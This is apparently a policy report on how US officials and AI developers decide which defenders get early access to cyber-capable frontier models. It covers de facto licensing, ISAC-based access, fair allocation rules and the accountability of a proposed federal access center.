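Accounts differ on how far officials chose those companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says more mildly that the company was limiting the release at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Both may describe the same process, because if a company sends the government a list of names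 and waits for a reply before going ahead, the reply is in effect an approval.

OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from everyone, including defenders. The company expected to release GPT-5.6 widely within weeks, and the model is now one of its ordinary models.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Several critics argue that the administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, says the order had in effect created an involuntary licensing system and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and adds that the administration reportedly finished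 it in early August but declined to publish it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) made a similar argument in October. The charge is harder to dismiss as partisan because it comes from both a conservative-leaning think tank and a progressive one, which rarely agree about this administration.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross rejects that description. At the Black Hat conference in August, he said the order was meant to avoid regulation, which he thought would harm the industry and be out of date within 48 hours (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026). The text of the order supports him. Writers at Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed mandatory licensing anyway without an existing law authorizing it or a new one from Congress.

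But Commerce issued the June 12 directive under export control powers that the order doesn't mention. Section 3 of the order gives Commerce only an advisory role. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export control rules a "strained fit" for the case. It noted that in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. Anthropic obeyed the directive and negotiated instead of suing, so no court has ruled on whether it was lawful.

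Critics who call the process "licensing" are mostly right about the release of new frontier models. A developer can still refuse the government's request, but it now knows that a directive can arrive on a Friday evening and take its product off the market. OpenAI accepted its limits two weeks after that happened to a competitor. The term is less accurate for everyday decisions about which defenders may use a model that has already been released. Anthropic and OpenAI make thousands of those decisions, or expect to, and Anthropic mentions government review only for its top tier.

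### Getting access through an ISAC

Most early partners got their access as individual companies. JPMorgan Chase joined Project Glasswing on its own, even though it also helps govern FS-ISAC, the banks' information sharing center. Joining individually suits a bank with a large security team, but a town would benefit more if a center it already belongs to arranged its access.

The pilot that the Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced on September 4 is an attempt at this, because it involves MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find, rank and help fix vulnerabilities, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). The article doesn't include the number of participants or the name of the model, so it is unclear whether towns will get anything like the access that a large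 company has under Daybreak Red.

The pilot will test whether governments with very different resources can use the same tools. In one survey that StateScoop cited, 46% of state governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 35% of local governments. The researchers attributed the gap partly to money. If the volunteers are mainly states with well-run security offices, good results would be weak evidence that the tools would work for a county where one person handles all the computers.

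The pilot also does some of what CISA is asked to do under section 2(c), through an organization that CISA stopped funding a year earlier. The agency says it now prefers to help state and local governments directly, with grants, free tools and advice. It could still use the center's contacts, because the center already knows whom to call in each member town.

The developers' rules limit how an ISAC could share a model. OpenAI bars approved organizations from extending Daybreak to customers or other outsiders, and directs those that want to do so to a separate partner program, so an ISAC couldn't simply share one account with its members. Anthropic allows what it calls a managed service, in which an approved organization's own staff run the model on a customer's systems and the customer receives only the finished report or patch. If Anthropic accepted an ISAC on those terms, the center's analysts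 could examine water utilities' software without each utility having to apply for access or learn to use the model. The center would need enough analysts to do this and enough money to run the model.

A simpler job for an ISAC would be to vouch for its members. Anthropic already accepts membership in FIRST as evidence that a testing firm is genuine, and it could treat ISAC membership similarly. That would speed up the identity check for a small bank or utility. The ISAC would first have to make sure it screens its own applicants reliably, because a criminal who gets in today receives its bulletins, and under this arrangement would also receive a recommendation for access to a model that can find ways into networks.

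### Weaknesses in cryptography

Developers sometimes also have to decide whom to tell about what a model finds. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

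The government shared the news selectively. It briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported. On December 2, three days before the companies' announcement, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, but hospitals and community banks had no comparable warning.

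This order makes sense because coordinated disclosure relies on a product's maker to write a patch, and no single maker can repair a widely used encryption algorithm. Thousands of products contain it, and replacing it in all of them takes years. Attackers would know where to look from the algorithm's name alone. The companies could still give the public the most useful advice, to switch to the newer standards sooner, without explaining the mathematics.

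Partial secrecy also causes problems, because people start to guess. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Someone had evidently decided that this was safe to disclose, but the companies had not included it in their statement.

The NSA apparently wanted tighter control. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In their statement, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure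 but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Days earlier, on November 30, Anthropic had published a related discovery, a new attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the newer standards. Outside cryptographers could study the paper, and a panel of them concluded that the attack did not break the US standards. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they informed can study the December findings in the same way. Both companies have brought forward their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. A bank can adopt the same date, but it has to trust the companies that this is soon enough.

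## Could a government-led center share out access fairly?

A government-led center could probably get frontier models to small operators better than developers do now, but it would also give officials another way to favor some companies over others. To share out access fairly, the center would have to both reach the right organizations and follow a fair procedure. That procedure would tell applicants the criteria in advance, treat similar applicants alike, and give anyone refused the reasons and a chance to appeal.

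A center could share out access by a fair process without getting it to the hospitals that would benefit most, or the reverse. A lottery among all the country's hospitals would treat them equally, but the winners might have no staff who could run the model. An official who privately offered access to the five hospitals most at risk might choose well, but the other hospitals would have no way to find out why they were passed over.

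The procedures for deciding who gets access are currently weak. OpenAI warns on its form for subsidized access, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that submitting it "does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access" or a timeline. Under the June order, developers and officials choose trusted partners together, guided only by general aims, and the administration has not published its fuller framework. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital that officials pass over can't use it to demand an explanation.

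### A bank, a water utility and a volunteer

Suppose a center has to decide which of three applicants to serve first. All the figures in this example are invented.

A bank serves 5 million people, and its staff fix 80% of the flaws the model finds. If fixing 80% of the flaws protects 80% of the customers, which is a crude assumption, the bank protects 4 million people. A rural water utility serves 50,000 people and fixes 10% of its flaws, so it protects 5,000. A volunteer maintains a free software library that reaches 20 million people through other products. The volunteer patches every flaw, but only 30% of users install the patches, so 6 million people benefit.

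The center could favor whoever protects the most people, has the greatest need, or is best able to use the tool. It could also estimate how much harm each place would prevent, which takes more guesswork. Suppose a successful attack would cost each bank customer $20 and each library user $10, mostly in lost time. It would cost each of the utility's customers $2,000, because the town could go weeks without safe water. The bank has so much software that it needs ten places, while the others need one each. The bank's ten places would then prevent $80 million of harm, or $8 million per place. The library's one place would prevent $60 million, and the utility's would prevent $10 million.

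| Rule | Order if nobody has access yet | Order if the bank already has access from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Most people protected | Library (6 million), bank (4 million), utility (5,000) | Library, utility, bank |
| Greatest need | Utility, library, bank | Unchanged |
| Greatest ability to use the tool | Bank (80%), library (30%), utility (10%) | Unchanged |
| Most harm prevented per place | Library ($60 million), utility ($10 million), bank ($8 million) | Library, utility, bank |

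If the bank already has the model, giving it the same access again protects almost nobody new. Ranking applicants by ability would still put the bank first and so waste the center's places. The center could better use ability to judge how much help an applicant needs. It would also have to know who already has access, but Anthropic named only some of its first partners.

The harm rule is easy to manipulate, even though it looks the most sensible. If officials estimated the damage from unsafe water at $1,500 per person instead of $2,000, the utility's estimate of harm prevented would fall to $7.5 million, and it would rank behind the bank. The figures also leave out the 14 million library users who don't install the patch and may be worse off once attackers study it.

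The utility can't protect as many people as the library. Even if an engineer helped it fix 60% of its flaws instead of 10%, it would protect only 30,000 people. But a team that ran the model for 200 such utilities would protect 1 million people if it fixed 10% of their flaws, and 6 million, as many as the library, if it fixed 60%. A center could organize that team, which one utility could not do alone.

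Security researchers have proposed similar ways of choosing. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) suggest starting by either equipping security and cloud companies that already serve many customers or protecting the systems whose failure would do the most damage. Among civilian systems, they put energy, water, transport and communications first. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover, since a well-protected power grid may be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days. Software that many industries share also gets priority, so the utility and the library would both have a good claim under their approach, and the bank would have a weaker one.

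### What officials can see and developers can't

Officials know things about attackers and targets that an AI company doesn't. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives this as one reason the government should lead. For example, a developer may know that a port authority has applied for its model, while an intelligence agency may know that foreign hackers are already inside three other ports, or that the military would need one of them in a war.

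A center that works across industries can also help identify products that matter to all of them. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, such as those that control remote access. The center could offer the model to the manufacturers of such devices before dealing with thousands of their customers.

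Officials could pass this knowledge on without choosing who gets access, for example by sending developers a ranked list of industries and products. That would be quicker than setting up a center. In both cases, though, part of the reason for a decision would be classified, so applicants couldn't read or dispute that part.

A center could also help extend access to governments with few security staff. In a 2024 survey reported by StateScoop, 80% of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security told Cybersecurity Dive that state and local governments are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country". His organization runs MS-ISAC and is working with OpenAI, so it would gain from more attention to the problem, but the survey supports his point about resources.

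A single vetting process that developers accepted could also save applicants work. A town that wants models from both Anthropic and OpenAI has to satisfy two companies with different security requirements. Mistakes would matter more under a shared process, though, because a wrongful refusal could shut the town out of every model, and a criminal who fooled the center could get into all of them. Developers should therefore remain free to accept an organization that the center has refused.

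Finally, a center could reduce the power of any one developer, which can now change its terms at any time. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the White House budget office and the national cyber director to negotiate agreements that cover both current and future models. A hospital that depended on a model would have some protection if the developer wanted to change its terms. But it would depend more on officials, whose record is mixed.

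### Should access depend on ISAC membership?

The simplest way to run such a center would be to give access to members of the existing ISACs, since ISAC staff already know them. But membership usually costs money, so a town that left MS-ISAC to save on fees would lose access to the AI model as well as the bulletins.

Critics can overstate how far the ISACs favor large companies, since MS-ISAC serves thousands of public bodies, including schools and public hospitals. The bias is clearer in their governance, because the members that pay the most control the boards of the finance and technology centers. Membership totals don't show how many small operators haven't joined.

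A membership requirement would exclude the volunteer who maintains the library, because an unpaid maintainer has little reason to belong to any industry's center. Yet the library came first under two of the four rules, and this applicant protects the most people. It would be better to treat membership as evidence that an applicant is genuine and give non-members another way to qualify.

An ISAC can also help organizations use the models. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC combines model access with guided training and hands-on assistance for a first group of public bodies and water systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

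There is little evidence that a government would favor smaller organizations more than developers do. Ee and Kraprayoon describe Anthropic's first group of partners, which the company chose itself, as "heavily weighted toward large U.S. firms". But when officials had a say in June over who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, they don't appear to have reserved any places for small utilities or hospitals either.

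### Conflicts of interest among companies

AI developers would have to take part in the selection, because they know what their models can do and a voluntary order can't force them to supply those models. They also compete for the applicants' business. For example, two applicants might sell rival code scanners, one built on Anthropic's model and the other on OpenAI's. If Anthropic's representative helped decide which of them got a new model first, the decision could affect Anthropic's sales as well as the country's security.

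Google and Amazon were both launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both also develop their own AI models and have made deals to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. A panel discussing an application from either company would find it hard to say whether the applicant should count as a partner, a supplier or a rival.

Finding neutral experts would be difficult too. In August, more than 150 organizations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They included Anthropic, Google, large banks, most of the best-known security companies and the Center for Internet Security, which announced its pilot with OpenAI the following week. Neither signing a letter nor running a pilot is improper, but a panel that excluded everyone with a connection to OpenAI would lose many of the people who understand the work.

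### Officials as users and judges

The government may have its own reasons to keep the number of users small. In spring 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give its Mythos model to about 70 more companies that Anthropic had approved, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. About 50 organizations, including the NSA, already had access. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

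If capacity was short, every new company could have slowed the NSA's own work. But an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government. A larger expansion went ahead by early June, so the White House's objection either wasn't binding or didn't last. Officials also worried about security, and outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered. A fair procedure would have required the White House to give its reasons to the 70 companies.

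Political motives are even harder to rule out. After the June order that made Anthropic switch off its newest models, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It would prefer developers to voluntarily show new models to CAISI, the government's testing office, a few weeks before release. The government could then prepare for threats without helping to choose a company's customers.

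"Inevitably" is too strong, but the risk exists even if no official is corrupt, because a company that needs early access next year may hesitate to criticize the department that runs the center. However, the administration used export controls against Anthropic without a center, so not building one wouldn't remove that power. Published rules might even restrain its use, if officials couldn't bypass them.

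### Defenders outside the United States

The volunteer in the example, who protects more people than any other applicant, might live in Germany. The library would be just as important to American users, but the volunteer would have been ineligible to use Mythos 5 in late June, when the government let Anthropic restore access only to "US organizations", as DW reported.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that important parts of the world's digital infrastructure lie outside the United States, and that defenders in allied countries need engineers and working tools as well as model access. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy examines how American control over releases affects other countries' access to frontier models and their independence in AI.

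AI developers sell around the world, so they have a commercial reason to include foreigners. OpenAI said in September that it planned to extend its subsidized program to partner countries within weeks. A federal department answers to American voters and may find it harder to defend giving scarce places to people abroad. It would need a rule that judged shared software by where people use it, regardless of where its maintainer lives.

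### How CSIS, IAPS and OpenAI would reach defenders

The main proposals for reaching defenders include more than access to a model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls on Congress to fund security work by open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities. It also recommends that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that sets priorities and shares guidance, and that technology companies release some of their defensive tools as open-source software.

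CSIS also proposes a new federally funded research and development center, the same kind of body as the Carnegie Mellon institute that ran VINCE. The center could anonymize reports of break-ins, help coordinate patches and publish trends every quarter as "a trusted, independent information layer". CISA would design the reporting system and then hand the routine data work to the center. CSIS doesn't propose that the center choose who gets a model early, but a center with no products to sell would be a better candidate for that job than a panel of AI companies.

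CSIS wants the government to be as open as possible about the criteria, process and reasons behind its reviews of new models. The argument would apply equally well to selecting partners, since companies can plan around published rules.

In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Jam Kraprayoon warns that access to a powerful model alone won't make a hospital with a small security team safer. The hospital also needs tools that fit its daily work, skilled people to install them, and realistic tests. Kraprayoon also wants support for small defense contractors. They make up about 80% of the companies in the defense industry, and Chinese hackers have used them to reach larger targets.

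Ee and Kraprayoon propose paying engineers to work temporarily inside hospitals and utilities, as the software company Palantir has done with its military customers. They also mention a national service program, modeled on AmeriCorps, that would train people for this work. Before anyone connects an AI tool to real pumps, national laboratories could test it on a "digital twin", a software copy of the control system. The government's health research agency already has a program of more than $40 million, called UPGRADE, to develop automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One UPGRADE team is building digital twins of whole hospitals.

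Access also depends on price. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so they want the government to negotiate access to cheaper models too. For many utilities, a cheap model and a visiting engineer would probably be worth more than a place among the trusted partners. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also want AI systems that suggest other protections when an operator can't install a patch.

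IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests that the government offer developers incentives to prioritize "strategic defenders", including infrastructure operators, cloud providers and security researchers. Developers would still make the choice, but they would have more reason to choose organizations that pay little. The IAPS proposals have several ideas and some people in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate institutions would be.

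OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on October 21, 2026, describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI wants governments to help defenders get that AI, encourage investment in cybersecurity and modernize old defenses. It also wants the law to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control.

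OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, since it sells the kind of AI it wants defenders to use. More public spending on AI-based defense would probably bring it customers. TechInformed described OpenAI's April plan to admit many vetted defenders instead of a small group. The plan is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants a large market.

OpenAI has backed the idea with a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support, which it hopes defenders will use within six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, September 2026). It gives priority to operators of essential services such as water and power, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, so both the utility and the volunteer in the example could apply. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that Daybreak's users include thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved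 organizations and workspaces, but it didn't say how many of these are small.

OpenAI sets the price of its own service, so the subsidy may cost it much less than $1 billion. A town that builds its security work around Daybreak may face a bill when the credits run out. Before sending towns to the program, a center should find out what they would pay in the seventh month and whether they could easily switch to another company's model.

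The government has promised much less money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order does not make clear how agencies would pay for expanded services to state and local authorities. A federal center without its own budget might depend on developers' donations and would then have trouble telling a donor to stay out of decisions about who gets access.

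### What fairer rules would cost

Any procedure for deciding who gets access uses up part of the head start that access gives defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually lag the leading models by about eight months. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. If defenders have a six-month head start, an eight-week selection process uses almost a third of it.

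**Published criteria** would take a few weeks to write but would save time later, because applicants could see whether they had a chance. They would also reveal some sensitive information. If the center announced that it was giving priority to makers of a certain pump controller, attackers would learn where officials saw a weakness. The center could publish the general rules and their weights while keeping the intelligence behind a particular score classified. Refused applicants would then get only part of the reason, but that is more than they get now.

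**Reserved places** for small operators would protect fewer people if each place went to a single utility. In the example, moving a place from the library to one utility would leave almost 6 million fewer people protected. Moving it to a team that serves 200 utilities would leave at most 5 million fewer protected, and no fewer if the team fixed 60% of the flaws. The center should therefore reserve places for such teams, which an ISAC or a security company could run. Some places might stay empty while small operators dealt with the paperwork, so the center could release any that were still unclaimed after a month.

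**Staff help** would cost the most, and it would be slow at first because an engineer needs time to learn how a water plant works before changing anything. Outside engineers would also need background checks, since they would see each plant's weaknesses. Still, this is probably the most valuable remedy, because most of the other rules only determine who receives the model, and an operator that can't use the model doesn't benefit from receiving it.

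Conflict-of-interest rules would require panel members to disclose their customers, investments and contracts, and to withdraw from decisions involving any of them. Companies would have to reveal some business secrets, and meetings would take longer to arrange. If the rules were too strict, few experts would be able to take part. A better arrangement would let developers advise on what a model can do and how an applicant might misuse it, but not vote on which applicants get access first. A developer that refused to give access to an applicant the panel had chosen would have to explain why in writing.

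**Time limits** could apply to decisions on applications and to the places granted. A two-week deadline for decisions would keep applications moving but might lead staff to reject difficult cases just to meet it. An expiry date would free up places held by organizations that had since obtained the model elsewhere. But it could interrupt repairs, as the government's action did in June, so users should be able to finish work on flaws they have already found.

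**Separating vetting from threat sharing** would protect the exchange of warnings. Suppose a hospital tells its ISAC about a break-in on its network, then applies for access to an AI model a year later. If the same office handles both the report and the application, its staff may decide the hospital is careless, and other hospitals will learn to keep quiet about break-ins. Using two bodies would also mean less information for a thief to steal in one place.

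However, separation could seriously delay urgent warnings. If criminals are inside the hospital's network today, they could use the model as soon as the hospital gets it, so the people who approve access need to know at once. The body that receives threat reports could be allowed to pause an application for two weeks without giving a reason. This would sometimes be unfair to an applicant, but the harm would be small and temporary.

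The center could avoid many of these problems by leaving large companies out. A bank with a big security team can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI directly. If the center handled only small operators and the volunteers who maintain shared software, officials would have less to offer powerful firms or withhold from them, and developers would have fewer valuable customers to compete for. The center would lose some influence over how developers treat the largest companies, but it could spend its money on engineers.

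## How could such a center be held accountable?

Rules about who gets access restrain officials only if someone outside the center can find out whether officials follow the rules and can act if they don't. An agency program, a clearinghouse shared by several departments, and a member-run nonprofit would each answer to different people.

| Form | To whom it answers | For what | Penalty for failure |
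|---|---|---|---|
| Program inside one agency, such as CISA | Its department's secretary, the president and the committees of Congress that fund it | Its legal duties, its spending and its records | Congress can cut its budget, the president can fire its leaders, and a court can overturn some decisions |
| Clearinghouse shared by several departments, such as Gold Eagle | The president, and each department's own secretary, committees and inspector general | One sentence of duties in an executive order | The president can reassign or close it |
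| Nonprofit run by its members, such as FS-ISAC | A board that the members elect | Its bylaws and its contracts with members | Members can vote out the board, leave or sue for breach of contract |

An agency program is the easiest of these to hold to account, because one official is in charge and Congress can call that official to testify. Gold Eagle is harder because Treasury manages it but relies on CISA's servers. If someone stole its list of unpatched flaws, each agency could blame the other. A nonprofit answers only to its members, so a town that can't afford the dues has no vote, even if the center's choices determine whether the town gets help.

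Cutting the center's funding is also a clumsy penalty because it hurts the organizations that rely on the center, as happened when MS-ISAC lost federal funding.

### What each oversight tool reaches

Congress has the most power over a federal center because it can fund the center, question its managers under oath and abolish it. In the week Trump signed the June order, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and infrastructure security, and its chair described months of briefings with the leading AI laboratories, according to Tech Policy Press. Three weeks earlier, 35 House members from both parties had asked National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross for a plan that covered who would be eligible for early access, who would vet them and how an organization that misused a model would lose access. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), they also requested a briefing within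 30 days and a written answer within 45.

A letter carries no penalty for a late or empty answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but its chair normally has to agree, and chairs rarely subpoena a president of their own party. This should be less of an obstacle from January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress.

Congress has less control through the budget over Gold Eagle than over an ordinary program, because the clearinghouse started with money the departments already had. The June order also makes its instructions "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency that does little can say that Congress didn't pay for more.

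The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. It could check how Gold Eagle ranks reports, or whether CISA has helped rural hospitals get security tools. Its recommendations aren't binding. It has also long had trouble getting access to the work of intelligence agencies, so its auditors might never see the NSA's test for covered models. They can audit how a nonprofit spends federal grants, but they mostly can't audit a center funded by members' dues.

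Inspectors general work inside departments and often see more than GAO does. Homeland Security's inspector general documented the collapse of CISA's automated sharing system. But each covers a single department, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, as part of the White House, has none. In the 2015 sharing law, Congress dealt with a similar problem by having several inspectors general report jointly, and it could do the same for a shared clearinghouse. Inspectors general also have limited independence, as Trump showed by firing about 17 of them in January 2025.

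Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The act doesn't cover private nonprofits, and the 2015 sharing law exempts the threat information that companies send in. The exemption makes sense for descriptions of unpatched flaws, but a center shouldn't use it to hide how many reports it received or how long they waited. Responses can also be slow. The backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request. If defenders have a head start of about six months, a hospital that asked for records on why officials had passed it over might not get them until the head start was ending.

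The Federal Advisory Committee Act would apply most naturally to a panel of outsiders that advised officials on which applicants to choose. Such a panel would normally have to meet in public, keep minutes and have a balanced membership, so it could not consist only of AI developers and large banks. Officials could avoid the law by consulting companies one at a time, and might also avoid it by letting the panel make the decisions itself, since the law is about advice. Homeland Security can exempt its own committees, as it did with CIPAC.

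Courts can overturn an arbitrary decision by a federal agency, but the person suing has to point to a final decision and a law that limits it. The June order is little help because an applicant can't sue officials for ignoring it. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government or its officials. Nearly every modern executive order includes this clause, so it isn't a special attempt to escape review.

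The clause does not bar constitutional claims. Anthropic won a ruling against the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label after a public dispute with the department, but it had a formal designation to challenge. A hospital missing from a secret list has nothing comparable to show a judge.

Privacy law would provide only some accountability. Federal agencies generally have to assess the privacy risks of a new system that collects identifiable information about the public, though national security systems are exempt. A center would hold applicants' identity documents and perhaps a few incident reports with patients' names left in by mistake. The assessment would cover what information the center keeps, how long it keeps it and who may see it, but not whether the center chose applicants fairly.

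Finally, a president can withdraw an executive order at any time. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the day he took office, and he deleted the energy pilot from another order before the pilot began. The next president could close Gold Eagle the same way, which would also end any promise to publish its results.

### The unpublished testing framework

The fight over the administration's framework for testing new models is the best evidence so far of how these tools work in practice. The agencies finished the framework at the end of July 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The Next Web reported that it wasn't classified at that point, but an official said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

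Everyone else had to rely on leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Semafor found companies worried that firms the White House hadn't briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the process. The public had also lost another source of information in June, when officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing office, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo.

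More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish its AI framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already requested it under the public records law. On September 1 it sued four federal offices to get the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

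On October 30, the government refused to release the key documents. It did so despite an agreement that the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

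| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 sharing law, internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | National security, the 2015 sharing law, confidential business information |

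The government said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This closely follows the standard legal wording and doesn't explain how a seven-page framework would help an attacker. The government also said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which developers had submitted for national security purposes.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the names of companies that hold a powerful hacking model, because thieves could use a list of them to choose targets. The House members' letter cited a report that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos in April through an outside vendor's systems. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that details of the tests could help attackers, but it sees no justification for hiding basic information such as the definition of a "covered model".

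Two of the legal grounds also look doubtful. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records, and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it since then, which the rules allow in some circumstances. The 2015 sharing law exempts threat indicators and defensive measures, and a list of approved customers isn't clearly one or the other. A judge could read the records privately and order the government to release the harmless parts, but no ruling on these claims was public in early November.

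Even the refusal showed that the 28 messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still clearing individual partners long after the limited release of GPT-5.6. The government also listed no terms for taking part in Gold Eagle, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. Perhaps nobody has written any, or perhaps CISA, which wasn't a defendant, holds them.

In June, the Brennan Center asked who would be responsible for testing, who would have the final say over whether a model is safe to release, and who else might influence these decisions. The order answers part of this, since the NSA's director decides which models count as covered. Formally, the developer has the final say on release, but after the June withdrawal no developer can rely on that. Nobody has explained publicly what happens if the 30 days run out before the government finishes its tests.

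Influence from outside the process is harder to trace, because publishing the framework would show who runs the tests but not who had contacted the president. David Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, yet according to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, he helped persuade Trump to hold back the order in May and dropped his opposition once the review period was cut from 90 days to 30.

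### A hospital network that is refused

Suppose a network of six hospitals asks an AI developer for early access to a new covered model and is refused. A competing network receives access and soon advertises that it protects patients' records with the most advanced AI available.

Under the present order, the refused network would struggle to find out who made the decision. The developer and the government "collaborate" to select partners, so the developer can say that officials never cleared the network, and officials can say that the developer chose its own customers. A member of Congress could write a letter, and CISA could call the developer on the network's behalf, but CISA couldn't make the developer reverse the refusal.

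A records request would probably fail, since the government has already withheld messages of this kind. A lawsuit against the government would have to get past section 5(c) and show that officials had made a final decision. Suing the developer would be no easier, because a private company can usually choose its customers. The network's lawyers would probably advise it to apply for one of the developer's ordinary security programs, buy a product built on the model, or wait for the general release.

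The same refusal could be handled differently under a statute that required reasons and allowed an appeal. Suppose the center has 14 days to decide, five more to send written reasons, and another 14 for an appeal to an official who had no part in the decision. The procedure would take 33 days, a little under a fifth of a six-month head start.

The center's letter explains that it rejected the application because the network's logins are too easy to steal and its main software supplier already has the model. The network replaces the logins within a week. On appeal, it shows that the supplier's product runs in only two of its six hospitals, and the reviewer sends the application back for a new decision. The network never sees its competitor's confidential application, but the center tells the network its own score on each published criterion and what score was enough to get in.

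The procedure would be weaker if the reason were secret, such as when an intelligence agency suspected someone on the network's staff. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine the evidence, but the network would learn only that the problem concerned security. An appeal to a judge should follow, but it might take longer than the head start lasts, so the appeal would mainly help correct the rules before the next model arrives.

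A statute would also have to bind the developer, or a successful appeal might have no effect. A draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would do this for a different group. It would require developers of covered frontier models to give controlled access to eligible maintainers of critical open-source software, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). A volunteer whom a developer turned away could then argue that they were eligible, a question a court can decide.

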